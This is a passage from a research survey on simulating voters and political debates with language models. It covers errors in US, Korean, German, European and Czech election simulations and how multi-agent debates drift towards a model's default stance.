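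These errors are measured in the margin between the parties, which changes by two points for every point of vote share. In the units of the bias metric, Verasight's simulation was off by about +2.9, Jonaitis and colleagues' by about −2.3, and GPT-4o's best result for 2024 by −3.0. The good simulations miss by similar amounts, but no longer in the same direction.

### Why the two midterm simulations missed in opposite directions

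Verasight's adjustment to the 2024 result is the most obvious possible cause of the errors. Trump won the 2024 national vote by about 1.5 points, so a population matched to that result started almost 16 points away from the 2026 House result, and GPT-6 had to predict the shift. This explanation fits Verasight's finding that the errors were largest among young voters, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024, whose past behaviour and party help least in predicting their votes. But it remains a conjecture, and testing it would require running the same personas without the adjustment and comparing the results.

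News exposure is the only factor tested in a randomised experiment. Jonaitis and colleagues randomly assigned personas to form a judgement from news or to answer without it, and those who read news gave the Democrats a larger lead. The uncertainty was substantial, so the direction of the effect is plausible but its size is unknown. It is also unclear whether the news made the personas more accurate. Reports of an unpopular president could move simulated voters the way they moved real ones, or the model could overreact to whatever it has just read.

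The content of the personas is a better-supported explanation. Jonaitis and colleagues found that their full design produced a more Democratic vote than personas with only demographic facts. The full design added biographies, memories, news and step-by-step answering together, so they can't say how much each contributed. The biographies are a strong candidate, because Li and colleagues found that model-written detail moved the simulated vote left in three earlier elections. Those experiments used different models and years, so it is an inference that the biographies had the same effect here.

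A pull toward an even split could also have contributed to Verasight's error. In a landslide, a model that keeps every group close to 50–50 will understate the winning party, so it would make the opposite error in a Republican landslide. Verasight reported compressed group differences in both the Senate test and its June study, but nobody has shown that the compression caused the Republican error.

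The two studies also used different contests and designs, so their results can't isolate any of these causes. A cleaner experiment would use one model and one set of voters, and vary the 2024 adjustment, the biographies and the news separately. The forecasts would need to be recorded before an election, because once the results are known it is too easy to find the combination that would have been right.

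## Simulated voters in other countries, languages and party systems

In a two-party race, every error helps one party at the other's expense, so a single signed number can describe the skew. With five or six parties, a simulation can also leave a party out, or give its votes to a similar party, without leaning left or right overall. Researchers who simulate such elections usually report the mean absolute error. This resembles the absolute error used for American states, but it is averaged over parties or candidates, with equal weight for each. It tends to shrink as more parties are included, because most of the extra parties are small, and giving no votes to a party that won 2 percent adds an error of only 2 points. This makes the figure hard to compare between countries.

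### What a mostly English corpus gets wrong about other countries

*Vox Populi, Vox AI?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz, 2024) cites estimates that more than half of web content is in English and less than 5 percent is in German. The paper argues that a model trained on little local text may assume that voters are divided over the same issues as Americans, even where they are not. Online arguments also tend to reduce politics to two camps, and the people who write them are more partisan than the electorate. Few of these arguments reflect voters who find three parties acceptable and choose among them in the last week of a campaign.

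Ku, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had models predict Taiwanese respondents' answers to some survey questions from their answers to others. The models were right 67 percent of the time on partisan attitudes but only 23 percent on sovereignty, which divides Taiwan's parties and has no close American counterpart. Some of that gap may be because the questions had different numbers of possible answers.

For *Beyond Western Politics*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) at Enkrypt AI showed six models pairs of sentences that differed only in the party or leader named, and asked which was more plausible. With American parties, the models chose the Democrats for positive statements 600 times and the Republicans 48 times. With Indian parties, they chose the governing BJP most often for both positive and negative statements, which isn't a lean for or against the party. The models may pick the party that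 appears most often in their training data, which would also explain why smaller parties disappear from simulations.

### Korean voters built from a census

Korean elections are well suited to checking for these errors. Conservatives dominate the Gyeongsang region in the south-east, and the Democratic Party, the main progressive party, dominates Jeolla in the south-west. The conservative party has changed its name several times since 2012, and a third candidate sometimes wins a large share of the vote. In *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation*, Sungwoo Kang (2026) simulated three presidential elections, two parliamentary elections and one local election held between 2017 and 2025.

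For each election, Kang drew 5,000 voters from census records, matching the population by age, sex, province, education and marital status. Kang then assigned each voter a political orientation, using probabilities from a long-running social survey for people with similar characteristics. That survey divides Koreans almost equally into conservatives, moderates and progressives. Gallup Korea's share of moderates is about 48 percent when "don't know" answers are counted as moderate, so Kang relabelled some simulated partisans as moderates to match. Kang then prompted a model with each profile and a description of the election in Korean, and the model generated a short reason and a vote.

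The main model was Qwen3-30B, from China. Kang also ran EXAONE 4.0, which LG developed with Korean as a main language, and small versions of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1.

In the first version, 97 percent of moderates voted for the progressive candidate. Kang then made four changes to the prompts:

- naming the Korean parties that conservatives and progressives tend to like
- describing moderates as people who have voted for both camps and judge candidates on their merits
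- telling the model to answer as the voter and not from an AI's perspective
- telling it to vote in line with the profile's orientation

With these changes, the figure fell to 59 percent. A third figure, 82 percent, comes from a separate comparison with a bare prompt that contained demographic facts and an instruction to pretend to be a Korean voter. The two baselines are easy to confuse because the paper's abstract uses "vanilla" for the 97 percent figure, while its main text uses it for the bare prompt.

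The averages of 82 and 59 percent cover two models and five elections, and they hide a lot of variation:

| Election | Qwen3, bare | Qwen3, full | EXAONE, bare | EXAONE, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 presidential | 99 | 95 | 75 | 91 |
| 2020 parliamentary | 100 | 56 | 99 | 67 |
| 2022 presidential | 98 | 45 | 86 | 28 |
| 2024 parliamentary | 2 | 44 | 100 | 63 |
| 2025 presidential | 70 | 74 | 96 | 32 |

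In three of the ten cases, the full prompt shifted simulated moderates toward the progressives. One of these shifts corrected an extreme error in the other direction. With the bare prompt, Qwen3 had given the progressives only 2 percent of moderates' votes in 2024.

The full prompt cut the mean absolute error in vote shares from 36.8 points to 7.1. But it picked the winner in seven of the ten cases, the same as the bare prompt, and always predicting the Democrats would have picked eight. It is also unclear how much the models learned about Korean moderates from the new wording. Unlike the bare prompt, the full prompt identified which voters were moderate, and it described moderates as about equally likely to support either side, so a result closer to 50 percent partly repeats that description. The same description would cause an error in a year when real moderates shifted toward the same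 side.

### Opposite errors in the 2025 election

Lee Jae-myung, the Democratic candidate, won South Korea's 2025 presidential election with 49.4 percent of the vote, against 41.2 percent for the conservative Kim Moon-soo. Qwen3's simulation gave Lee 61.3 percent, 11.8 points too high, while EXAONE's gave Kim 58.4 percent, 17.2 points too high.

These errors are inflated because the simulated ballot had only two candidates, while in the real election another conservative, Lee Jun-seok, won 8.3 percent of the vote. Lee Jae-myung's share of the vote for the two main candidates was 49.4/(49.4 + 41.2), or 54.5 percent. Compared with that share, Qwen3's result was 6.8 points too progressive and EXAONE's was 12.9 points too conservative. The two models still produce different winners, so a researcher who had used only one of them could have concluded either that language models make Koreans seem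 too progressive or that they make them seem too conservative, depending on the model.

Individual models don't have a fixed lean either. In the parliamentary elections of 2020 and 2024, both of which the Democrats won, Qwen3 gave them about 4 points too little and had the conservatives winning. The simulated voters chose between party labels, such as "Democratic Party candidate", rather than actual candidates. Kang suspects that the labels contributed to the error, and reran the 2024 election with the real candidates in 244 constituencies. Qwen3 then correctly put the Democrats first, but by 124 seats to 118, when the real result was 155 to 86.

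EXAONE, which was trained on plenty of Korean text, predicted both parliamentary winners correctly. The small DeepSeek model, which has no such specialisation, did too, so EXAONE's result may not mean that Korean training helps a model interpret the labels.

### A candidate who almost disappeared

Ahn Cheol-soo, a centrist, won 21.4 percent of the vote in South Korea's five-way presidential election in 2017. In Qwen3's simulation, he won 0.9 percent. Most of his missing votes went to the winner, Moon Jae-in, who got 71 percent in the simulation and 41 percent in reality.

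Kang searched for Ahn's name in the reasons the simulated voters gave and found a different problem in each model. EXAONE's voters mentioned him in only 0.7 percent of cases, but nearly all who did voted for him. Qwen3's voters mentioned him in 10.6 percent of cases, but only about one in fourteen of those voted for him. EXAONE's voters seem to have overlooked Ahn, while Qwen3's considered him more often but usually chose a major candidate.

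The sampling settings may have contributed too. Kang ran the models at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely word, and at 0.5 the chance of each option is proportional to the square of its original probability. Suppose every simulated voter picked a name in a single step, with the real national shares as probabilities:

| | Moon | Hong | Ahn | Yoo | Sim |
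|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real share (%) | 41.1 | 24.0 | 21.4 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Share at temperature 0.5 (%) | 60 | 21 | 16 | 2 | 1 |

The simulated voters wrote a reason before voting, so the real effect would differ from this estimate. The estimate also can't explain why Ahn nearly disappeared. But it shows that a setting with no political content can help a front-runner and almost eliminate small candidates.

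Kang then rewrote the description of the election. The new version listed Ahn first, described his pledges in as much detail as those of the two main candidates, and presented the contest as a three-way race. Ahn's share rose to 18.8 percent, and the mean absolute error fell from 13.3 points to 5.1.

Kang says that the rewording added only information that was public before election day, including the three-way race in the polls. A careful designer could have written the same text in 2017. However, Kang used hindsight to choose which candidate to promote, after seeing that the simulation had missed him. The rewording did not promote Yoo Seung-min, who won 6.8 percent of the vote, and his simulated share fell from 0.5 percent to zero.

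The rewording also changed the order, the detail and the story together, and was tested in only one model. Any candidate listed first and described as a serious contender might have gained as much. One check would be to reword the prompt the same way for Yoo. If he also rose to nearly 20 percent, the wording would explain both gains, and the accuracy of Ahn's share would be a coincidence.

A prompt designed to help third candidates could make a simulation less accurate, because models don't always underestimate their support. When Kang added Lee Jun-seok to the simulated ballot for South Korea's 2025 presidential election, Llama gave him 13.8 percent of the vote, EXAONE 25.0 percent and DeepSeek 31.8 percent. He actually won 8.3 percent. A fairer procedure would set the rules for the prompt before the election, for example by shuffling the candidates' order and giving each the same amount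 of space.

### Regional loyalties

In the simulated parliamentary elections, the four models on average underestimated the Democrats by about 30 points in South Jeolla and the conservatives by 25 to 28 points in Daegu, a city in the Gyeongsang region. Kang calls this "regional polarization collapse". The errors partly cancel in the national total.

Some of this flattening probably happened before any votes were simulated. The social survey classed 56 percent of people in Jeolla as progressive and 28 percent as moderate. After the adjustment to Gallup's figures, the simulated Jeolla was 36 percent progressive and 50 percent moderate. If its progressives all voted Democratic, its conservatives all voted conservative and its moderates split evenly, as the prompt suggests, the Democrats would get 61 percent. In the 2022 presidential election, 86 percent of voters in South Jeolla voted progressive.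 Many people there who call themselves moderate evidently vote Democratic, and a description of moderates written for the whole country doesn't account for that.

The cause of the simulation's conservative tilt in these elections is still unknown. Kang attributes it to Gyeongsang's larger electorate, but that can't be right, because understating the conservative vote there would tilt the national total towards the Democrats.

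The models also understated a newer division, the gender gap among young voters. In the 2022 exit poll, support for the conservative Yoon Suk Yeol was 24.9 points higher among men in their twenties than among women of the same age. In the two best simulations, the gap was between 6 and 7 points. GPT-4o, by contrast, exaggerated the American gender gap. One reason for the difference may be that the Korean prompts included each voter's political orientation but not the dispute over feminism that divided young voters.

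### What the held-out local election adds

Kang trained an adapter, a small statistical model that weights simulated voters by their orientation, their province and the language model that played them. The training used five of the study's six elections and left out the local elections of June 2022. On those local elections, the adapter's error in the parties' vote shares was 1.57 points, compared with 2.29 for a plain average of the four language models. Both methods predicted the winning party correctly in 12 of 17 provinces and cities but picked the wrong party nationally.

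The adapter's weights seem to carry over to a new kind of election, although a gain of 0.7 points in one election is weak evidence. We can learn little about the simulation itself from this test, because the language models were released at least two years after the vote and their training text could have contained the results. The test also doesn't cover the rewording that fixed the simulated result for Ahn, because that was a change to the 2017 prompt.

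According to the abstract, the simulation correctly identified the dominant party in the local elections. This is true of EXAONE, which was right in 15 of the 17 contests, and of DeepSeek, but not of Qwen3, the study's main model, which predicted 12 Democratic wins when there were 5. Qwen3 had the best record in the three presidential elections, so choosing a model by that record would have led to the wrong prediction in the local ones.

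### Germany and the European Parliament

Von der Heyde and colleagues had GPT-3.5 simulate 1,905 respondents to a national survey on Germany's 2017 election. The German-language profiles included each respondent's religion, income, party loyalty, ideology and views on immigration and inequality. The model's vote matched the respondent's in only 46 percent of cases, even though its training text extended well past the election. A conventional regression with the same information did better for every party, but it was fitted to those respondents' real votes.

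The simulation had too many Green voters, Left voters and non-voters, and too few voters for the far-right AfD, the pro-business FDP and the smallest parties. The totals for the two largest parties, the conservative CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats, were about right. A left lean may explain part of this pattern, but the model also relied heavily on whether a profile named a party the person felt close to. Only half of the people who voted for the AfD, the FDP or a small party felt close to the party they chose, so the other half's profiles gave the model little indication of how they voted.

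Among real respondents, wanting less immigration made a Green vote less likely and an AfD vote more likely. The simulation reproduced the first effect but not the second. A model trained mainly on American politics can predict that such a person is unlikely to be on the left, but in Germany that still leaves several parties they could vote for.

The June 2024 European Parliament election was a harder test because the result did not yet exist. In *United in Diversity?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4-Turbo with profiles of 26,047 people from all 27 member states, taken from a survey conducted a year earlier. LMU Munich's *GPT-Based Predictions for the European Elections Differ Greatly From Conventional Polls* (2024) confirms that they collected the model's predictions before the vote.

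GPT-4-Turbo predicted an average turnout of 83 percent, but the actual average was 49 percent. It named the strongest party correctly in 11 of the 27 countries, and its estimates of the parties' vote shares were off by an average of 7 to 15 points. The errors were larger for parties outside the Green and left-wing groups. Some of the error must come from using year-old profiles, since people change their minds and new parties appear.

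Accuracy was better in western countries with widely used languages and worse in eastern ones, especially where people speak a Slavic language. A shortage of training text could explain this, but there is also a simpler possible explanation for the turnout results. A model that predicts high turnout nearly everywhere will look accurate where turnout is high and inaccurate where it is low, regardless of how much its training data covers each country. Llama 3.1 showed a similar east-west pattern, with larger errors on turnout and smaller ones on party shares.

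Forecasts can improve when they include past results. *Matching-LLM* (2024) adjusted each German party's simulated share using the 2017 and 2021 results, and completed its forecast before the February 2025 election. It identified the strongest party in 14 of 16 states, missing Hamburg and Berlin, where it seems to have overrated the Greens. *PoliticalSim* (2026), which simulates elections in seven countries, goes further and tells each simulated voter the national shares from the previous election. A simulation that uses past results needs to beat a forecast that simply repeats the last result before its accuracy can count as evidence of knowledge about the country.

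A language model can also favor the AfD. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on taxes, immigration and climate, and asked which party each should support. Gemini recommended the AfD to 29 percent of them, while a formula based on experts' ratings of the parties recommended it to about 19 percent. Gemini recommended the Left to under 2 percent, compared with 5 percent for the formula, and hardly ever recommended the BSW, a newer party that is hard to place on a left-right scale.

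Gemini was giving advice, so the results don't show how it would simulate the same people's votes, but they do show which parties it connects with which opinions. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula matched with the CDU/CSU or the FDP. When Gemini failed to recommend the Left to people whom the formula matched with it, it mostly recommended the Social Democrats instead. Gemini usually chose the correct side of politics but the wrong party on that side, an error that would barely show up in a left-right score.

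### An election the model already knew

A Czech study seems much more encouraging. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (Neruda, Bakoš et al., 2026) reconstructed the 2021 Czech parliamentary election from the profiles of 3,880 survey respondents. The profiles included items such as age, education, district, income and interest in politics, but no party loyalties or policy views. The best models missed the official vote shares by about 2.5 points on average, an error close to that of the last polls before the election.

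Instead of asking for one vote, the researchers asked for the probability that each person i would vote at all, and the probability of each party p if they did. The person's contribution to a party is the product of the two:

w(i, p) = P(votes | i) · P(p | i, votes)

Adding up these contributions for each party and dividing by the total across all parties gives each party's share. This helps small parties, which would get almost nothing if each simulated voter named only their most likely choice.

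The problem is that the models had already memorized the election result. When Neruda and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for it directly, the answer was off by only 0.5 points on average. The error from the profiles was much larger, so the model wasn't just copying the result, but it may still have used what it had memorized to keep the shares plausible. With nine options, the average share is only 11 percent, so an error of 2.5 points is less impressive than it would be in a two-party race.

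Neruda and colleagues put more weight on which parties attracted the same simulated voters. Profiles that favoured one of the two liberal or centre-right coalitions tended to favour the other, and the populist ANO shared its likely voters with the far-right SPD. These blocs match real Czech voting. A model couldn't produce them just by recalling national totals, but Czech journalists have described them often enough that they could also be in its training data.

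### Whose answers do models resemble?

Researchers can use surveys of values to look for cultural skew beyond elections. Durmus and colleagues (2023), as summarised by von der Heyde and colleagues, put questions from two international surveys to a language model. Its default answers were closest to those of Americans and Europeans. When they asked it to answer as someone from another country, its answers changed, but they reflected harmful stereotypes of that country.

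The problem persists in newer models. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) had GPT-5.4 play 2,012 Singaporeans from the World Values Survey and answer 27 questions about immigration and ethics. The average answers were moderately accurate, but individual answers varied too little. The patterns in which opinions tended to occur together in the same person also looked little like those among the human respondents.

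National averages can also hide how much a model's accuracy varies between groups of citizens. Lam and colleagues cite a study of Singapore by Tan and colleagues (2026), in which models simulated young, male, Chinese and Christian people more accurately than others. The models did much worse with Malay respondents aged 35 to 44. Most Singaporeans are ethnically Chinese, so a simulation could match the national figures fairly well while misrepresenting the Malay minority.

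A model's default stance also varies by country. Ricciuti (2025), in *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections*, had four models choose between a left-wing and a right-wing politician in ten countries, 100 times each and with no persona. They mostly chose the left, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked Giorgia Meloni, Italy's right-wing prime minister, in 70 of its 100 Italian votes. It refused to choose in 94 of the French votes and only 1 of the German ones. The pairs weren't equivalent, since the French choice was between Jean-Luc Mélenchon and Marine Le Pen and the German one was between two mainstream politicians. Still, if refusals depend this much on the country, researchers comparing simulated electorates could mistake differences in a model's refusal rate for differences between voters.

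### Does the local language help?

A prompt in the local language might draw on text by the people being simulated, but it might also give worse results because the model was trained on less text in that language. Von der Heyde and colleagues tested this in their European study with German, French, Polish, Swedish and Slovak prompts. GPT-4-Turbo's turnout predictions were generally less accurate than with English prompts, except in Poland, where they were already bad. For party shares, English worked better in Germany and Sweden and slightly worse in France and Poland. Llama 3.1 did worse in the local languages overall. Durmus and colleagues likewise found that translating the questions didn't reliably bring a model's answers closer to those of the language's speakers.

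These are older models, and the penalty for prompting in a smaller language has probably shrunk since. The Korean and Czech studies can't show whether it has, because they used only local-language prompts.

Information about the individual helped more consistently. In the European study, von der Heyde and colleagues ran the same profiles with and without people's political interest, ideology and attitudes to the EU. Predictions were worse without these details, whatever the language of the prompt. Every profile named the country and listed its main parties, so that information was not enough on its own. But researchers need surveys to learn people's attitudes, and the countries that models have the least information about are often those with the fewest surveys.

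## Simulated debates and the pull of the model's own opinion

Personas in the simulated elections did not know one another's opinions, whereas simulated debaters read one another's arguments. Even so, when a debater changes its opinion, another debater may not have persuaded it, because one language model usually writes every part and has a default stance of its own. Simulated debaters often end up near the same point on the opinion scale wherever they started. This point, called an attractor, tends to lie close to the model's default stance.

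### Partisans who drift towards the default

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, gave the first clear demonstration of this pull in politics. They had a language model write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, including each persona's views on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. They also created a default agent, whose only instruction was "You are an American", to show the model's views when it wasn't assigned a party.

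In each debate, a Republican, a Democrat and the default agent took turns speaking. Before the start and after each full cycle, every agent rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10. The agents never saw one another's ratings or their own earlier ones. The researchers ran each debate 40 times with different personas and averaged the results. The main experiments used GPT-3.5, and two smaller open models behaved similarly.

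The default agent's views barely changed, while the partisan agents moved towards them, fastest in the first cycle. On gun violence, racism and climate change, the default agent leaned towards the Democrats, so the Republicans' views shifted the most. On illegal immigration it favoured neither side, and both partisans moved towards the middle.

Taubenfeld and colleagues removed the default agent in case it had been persuading the partisans, but they still drifted towards the position it had held. Chuang and colleagues had found at about the same time that simulated debaters converge on scientifically accurate positions, possibly because they follow the better evidence. Evidence can't fully explain the partisans' drift, because no body of evidence settles how serious a problem racism or gun violence is on a scale from 0 to 10.

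The results for pairs from the same party are even harder to explain by persuasion. Two Republicans debating each other both became more moderate, as did two Democrats, although neither pair included an opponent to concede to. People seem to do the opposite. In an experiment by Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley (2023), Labour and Conservative supporters in England became more polarised after discussing government policy with their own side. The comparison is loose because the experiment differed in country, topics and measure. A seriousness rating also isn't quite a political position, because someone can consider gun violence a grave problem and still oppose gun control.

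The best evidence that the model determines where a debate ends comes from fine-tuning it. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked a persona 100 political questions, collected 20 answers to each, and fine-tuned the open model Mistral 7B on those 2,000 answers. They then reran the debates with the agents' original life stories. When the model had been trained on a Republican's answers, all three agents, including the Democrat, rated climate change as less serious and illegal immigration as more serious. In the debate on racism, the default agent's final rating fell from 8.4 to between 1.9 and 5.1, depending on how much of the model the training could alter.

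The life stories were the same before and after the training, so the change must have come from the model. But the training may also have changed how well the model plays a Democrat. The experiment therefore shows that the simulated debaters' opinions shift along with the model's default stance, but doesn't prove that the default stance causes the shift.

### Do Republican personas give more ground?

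Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, repeated the three-way debate with five other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2. They replaced broad topics with specific questions, such as whether gun laws should be stricter, and added opening and closing statements around ten rounds of argument. A model judge scored each statement from 1 to 7, so the debaters no longer rated themselves. They report that the Republican agents consistently moved towards the Democrats, while the Democratic and neutral agents stayed near their starting points.

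The individual debates are less consistent than that. In the standard debate on gun violence, with Llama 3.2 playing all three parts, the Republican first became more supportive of stricter laws and then more opposed to them. The Republicans moved towards the Democrats on most topics when the researchers told the agents that the debate was ending, but kept moving right when the researchers asked for one more ordinary round instead. Some of the reported shift may therefore be courtesy, since speakers often concede a point when summing up.

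All the agents started further right if the Republican spoke first and further left if the Democrat did, but the difference had largely disappeared by the end of the debate. An attractor would produce this pattern, because its pull outlasts the effect of the opening arguments.

Bandaru and colleagues also found that two Republican or two Democratic agents rarely hardened each other's views when they debated alone, which matches the earlier study. When a neutral agent was present, the two Republicans' views hardened on illegal immigration, and the two Democrats' views hardened on gun violence and abortion. In the all-Republican pairs, one agent typically dropped its persona and argued against the other.

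The word "debate" may lead the model to supply an opposing side when both speakers agree. If so, like-minded pairs could become more moderate as much because of that word as because of the model's politics. Taubenfeld and colleagues found no significant difference when they called the exchange a conversation, which counts against this explanation, although they used other models.

### Separating persuasion from the model's pull

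When two simulated debaters converge on a middle position, they may have persuaded each other, or the language model may have pulled both of them there. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, built a statistical model to separate these effects. Pairs of agents discussed 12 statements for five rounds, on subjects ranging from climate change and abortion to whether pizza is better than sushi. Each agent started with an assigned opinion between −2 (strongly disagree) and +2 (strongly agree). After every round, the researchers measured its opinion using both the statement and its negation.

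Leaving out the way the effects fade over time, agent i's change of opinion in one round is

Δxᵢ = α(xⱼ − xᵢ) + β(c − xᵢ) + γ(2 − xᵢ) + δ(x₁(0) − xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the agent's current opinion and xⱼ is its partner's. The four terms are:

- interaction, which moves the agent towards its partner
- topic bias, which moves it towards the attractor c
- agreement bias, which moves it towards "strongly agree", whatever the statement says
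- anchoring, which moves the second speaker towards the first speaker's original opinion, x₁(0)

In a simplified example that leaves out the other two terms, the agents start at +2 and −2, the attractor is at +1, the interaction strength α is 0.2 and the topic bias β is 0.4. In the first round, the agent at +2 moves by 0.2 × (−4) + 0.4 × (−1), or −1.2, and ends at 0.8. The agent at −2 moves by 0.2 × 4 + 0.4 × 3, or +2, and ends at 0. Their mean rises from 0 to 0.4, and after another round it is 0.64.

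The table compares this debate with one that has only interaction and one that has only topic bias:

| | Opinions after round 1 | Opinions after round 2 | Mean after round 2 | Gap after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both effects | 0.80 and 0.00 | 0.72 and 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Interaction only | 1.20 and −1.20 | 0.72 and −0.72 | 0 | 1.44 |
| Topic bias only | 1.60 and −0.80 | 1.36 and −0.08 | 0.64 | 1.44 |

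With these numbers, interaction alone and topic bias alone close the gap between the debaters equally fast, so a researcher who tracked only the gap could not tell which one caused the convergence. Tracking the debaters' mean opinion would separate the two. Interaction moves both debaters by equal amounts in opposite directions, which leaves the mean unchanged, so all of the mean's movement from 0 to 0.64 comes from bias.

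The equation also accounts for the like-minded pairs that became more moderate. If both agents start at +2, the interaction term has no effect because they agree, but the topic bias still moves them to 1.6 and then 1.36.

Brockers and colleagues fitted the full equation to their six language models, and in every model topic bias explained more of the opinion changes than any other single term. The attractors mostly matched the answers the models gave when assigned no opinion. They lay near the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate change and vaccination, and closer to neutral on matters of taste. Most of the change in opinion happened in the first round or two.

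The two models from commercial services, GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, changed their opinions least. Grok's debaters stayed about the same distance apart throughout. For both models, the estimated effect of interaction tended to be larger than that of topic bias, but Brockers and colleagues note that this is partly because the bias was so small. A debate in which nobody changes position avoids the pull of the model's own opinion, but it may be no more realistic, since real people sometimes change their minds.

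The calculation assumes that both debaters are equally open to persuasion. Suppose there is no topic bias, but the agent at −2 moves 25 percent of the way towards its partner each round and the agent at +2 moves only 15 percent. After one round they are at −1 and 1.4, and the mean has risen to 0.2. Under the equation, that rise would count as topic bias, even though it happened because one side's arguments work better on the model.

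Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) found evidence of such an imbalance in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*. They used 5,376 real debates from the website Debate.org and nearly 150,000 simulated conversations, in which four open models responded to people arguing a political case. The models accepted or built on the arguments of left-leaning speakers more often than those of right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position. For example, one speaker might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and another because it extends state power.

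The models in that study had no persona. If they respond similarly when playing a Republican, the Republican will be more easily persuaded than the Democrat it debates, and the debate will drift left even on a topic where the model's default stance is neutral. Elbouanani and colleagues largely erased or reversed the preference by fine-tuning on different political text, so it isn't a fixed property of language models.

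### Drifting towards "agree"

Agreement bias can look like a political lean, because its direction depends on how the researcher words the statement. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) had 50 agents, all played by Llama 3.2, discuss four policies for ten rounds. The agents started with mild or neutral views that balanced out on average, and each could move by at most one step per round on a scale from −2 to +2. When no agent held a fixed view, the average still rose by 0.66 on vaccine mandates, 0.77 on aggressive climate action and 0.78 on stricter immigration policy.

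The first two shifts would fit a left-leaning model, but the third goes the other way. A general tendency to agree would explain all three, but not the fourth topic, AI safety regulation, where the average rose by only 0.02. The model's views on each subject therefore probably matter too. Rerunning the debates with the opposite statements, such as one calling for looser immigration rules, would show how much of the drift comes from the wording.

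Berjawi and colleagues then fixed some of the agents at "strongly agree". With ten of the 50 fixed, the others moved by 1.49 to 1.92 points, close to the most they could move. The result for AI safety regulation is the most informative because that group hardly drifted on its own, so its shift of 1.49 points must come almost entirely from the fixed minority. On the other topics, the minority pushed the group in the direction it was already drifting. Berjawi and colleagues never fixed a minority at "strongly disagree", so it is unclear whether one could move the group as far against its drift.

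Who talks to whom also affects the drift. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, arranged 100 agents in networks and had them debate the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship remains the same after its crew has replaced every part. Half the agents started out strongly agreeing that it does, and half strongly disagreeing. When Llama 3.2 3B played the agents and the two camps had plenty of contact, most agents moved to the agreeing side within about 20 rounds. With Gemma 3 4B, the split stayed almost exactly even. Gemma's agents began to move only when the researchers told them what their neighbours thought, and then they also tended towards agreement if the network was well mixed.

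In some of the Llama runs, a minority of 30 or even 10 agreeing agents won over most of the group. Much of this shift could come from the network rather than from agreement drift. The shift was clearest when agents were linked only to the opposite camp. With a 70–30 split, all 70 disagreeing agents then heard only arguments for agreeing, while only 30 agents heard the reverse, so more agents had a reason to move towards agreement than away from it. Cau and colleagues always put the majority on the disagreeing side. Swapping the camps would have separated the effect of the network from agreement drift. The evenly split groups are better evidence of drift, because the network gives neither side an advantage there.

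A model's answer to one puzzle can't show whether it has a real opinion about ships or just tends to agree. Brockers and colleagues used negated statements to separate the two. They found an agreement bias in a larger Llama model that rivalled its topic bias, almost none in GPT-4o-mini and Grok, and a slight tendency to disagree in Qwen. Mixing statements for and against a policy, as Ceron and colleagues did in their questionnaires, also guards against mistaking agreement for opinion in debates.

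### How a group can amplify a small lean

The drift described so far takes a group to roughly where the model already stood. In some conditions, a group can go much further than any of its members would alone. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains this with an equation that physicists developed for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours. In its simplest form, for a choice between two options,

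m(t+1) = tanh[b(J·m(t) + h)]

Here m is the balance of opinion, from −1 when everyone chooses the first option to +1 when everyone chooses the second. The share choosing the second option is (1 + m)/2. J is the strength of conformity, h is the lean all agents share, and b is larger when the agents answer less randomly. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1.

Take b = 1 and a slight lean of h = 0.05. An agent that ignores the others picks the favoured option 52.5 percent of the time. Starting from an even split, the share of the group on the favoured side then develops as follows:

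| | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 8 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak conformity, J = 0.5 (%) | 52.5 | 54.4 | 54.8 | 54.9 | 55 |
| Strong conformity, J = 1.5 (%) | 52.5 | 61.6 | 77.5 | 92.5 | 94 |

With weak conformity, m settles near 0.10, and with strong conformity it settles near 0.88. The threshold is at b × J = 1. Below it, each round shifts opinion less than the one before, and the group stops close to where it began. Above it, a small majority gains more agents than it loses and grows until it includes almost everyone. In groups of three to ten agents, the usual size in such debates, chance makes the change around the threshold more gradual.

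The model's lean doesn't always decide the outcome. If less than about 45 percent of the strongly conforming group starts on the favoured side, the group moves the other way under the same equation, and only about 8 percent end up on the favoured side. In a simulated town meeting, the mix of people invited could therefore matter more than the model's politics.

Okawa tested the equation on choices between two arbitrary symbols and on assigning tasks to a man or a woman, and found the predicted pattern in several families of models. In more realistic tests, agents recommended investments or judged other models' answers. At low sampling temperatures, where answers varied little, the groups settled on a biased consensus within a round or two. None of these experiments simulated voters or partisans, so applying the result to politics is an inference. It seems most plausible for a group without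 strong assigned views, such as a panel of undecided voters. Committed partisans would each need a different h.

Near-unanimity doesn't prove that the agents influenced one another, either. Lowering the temperature increases b, which multiplies the shared lean as well as the conformity. Even with no conformity (J = 0), 88 percent of the agents choose the favoured option at the same lean of 0.05 and b = 20. Okawa also fitted the equation to several GPT models and got conformity values below zero, which would make their agents slightly inclined to disagree with one another.

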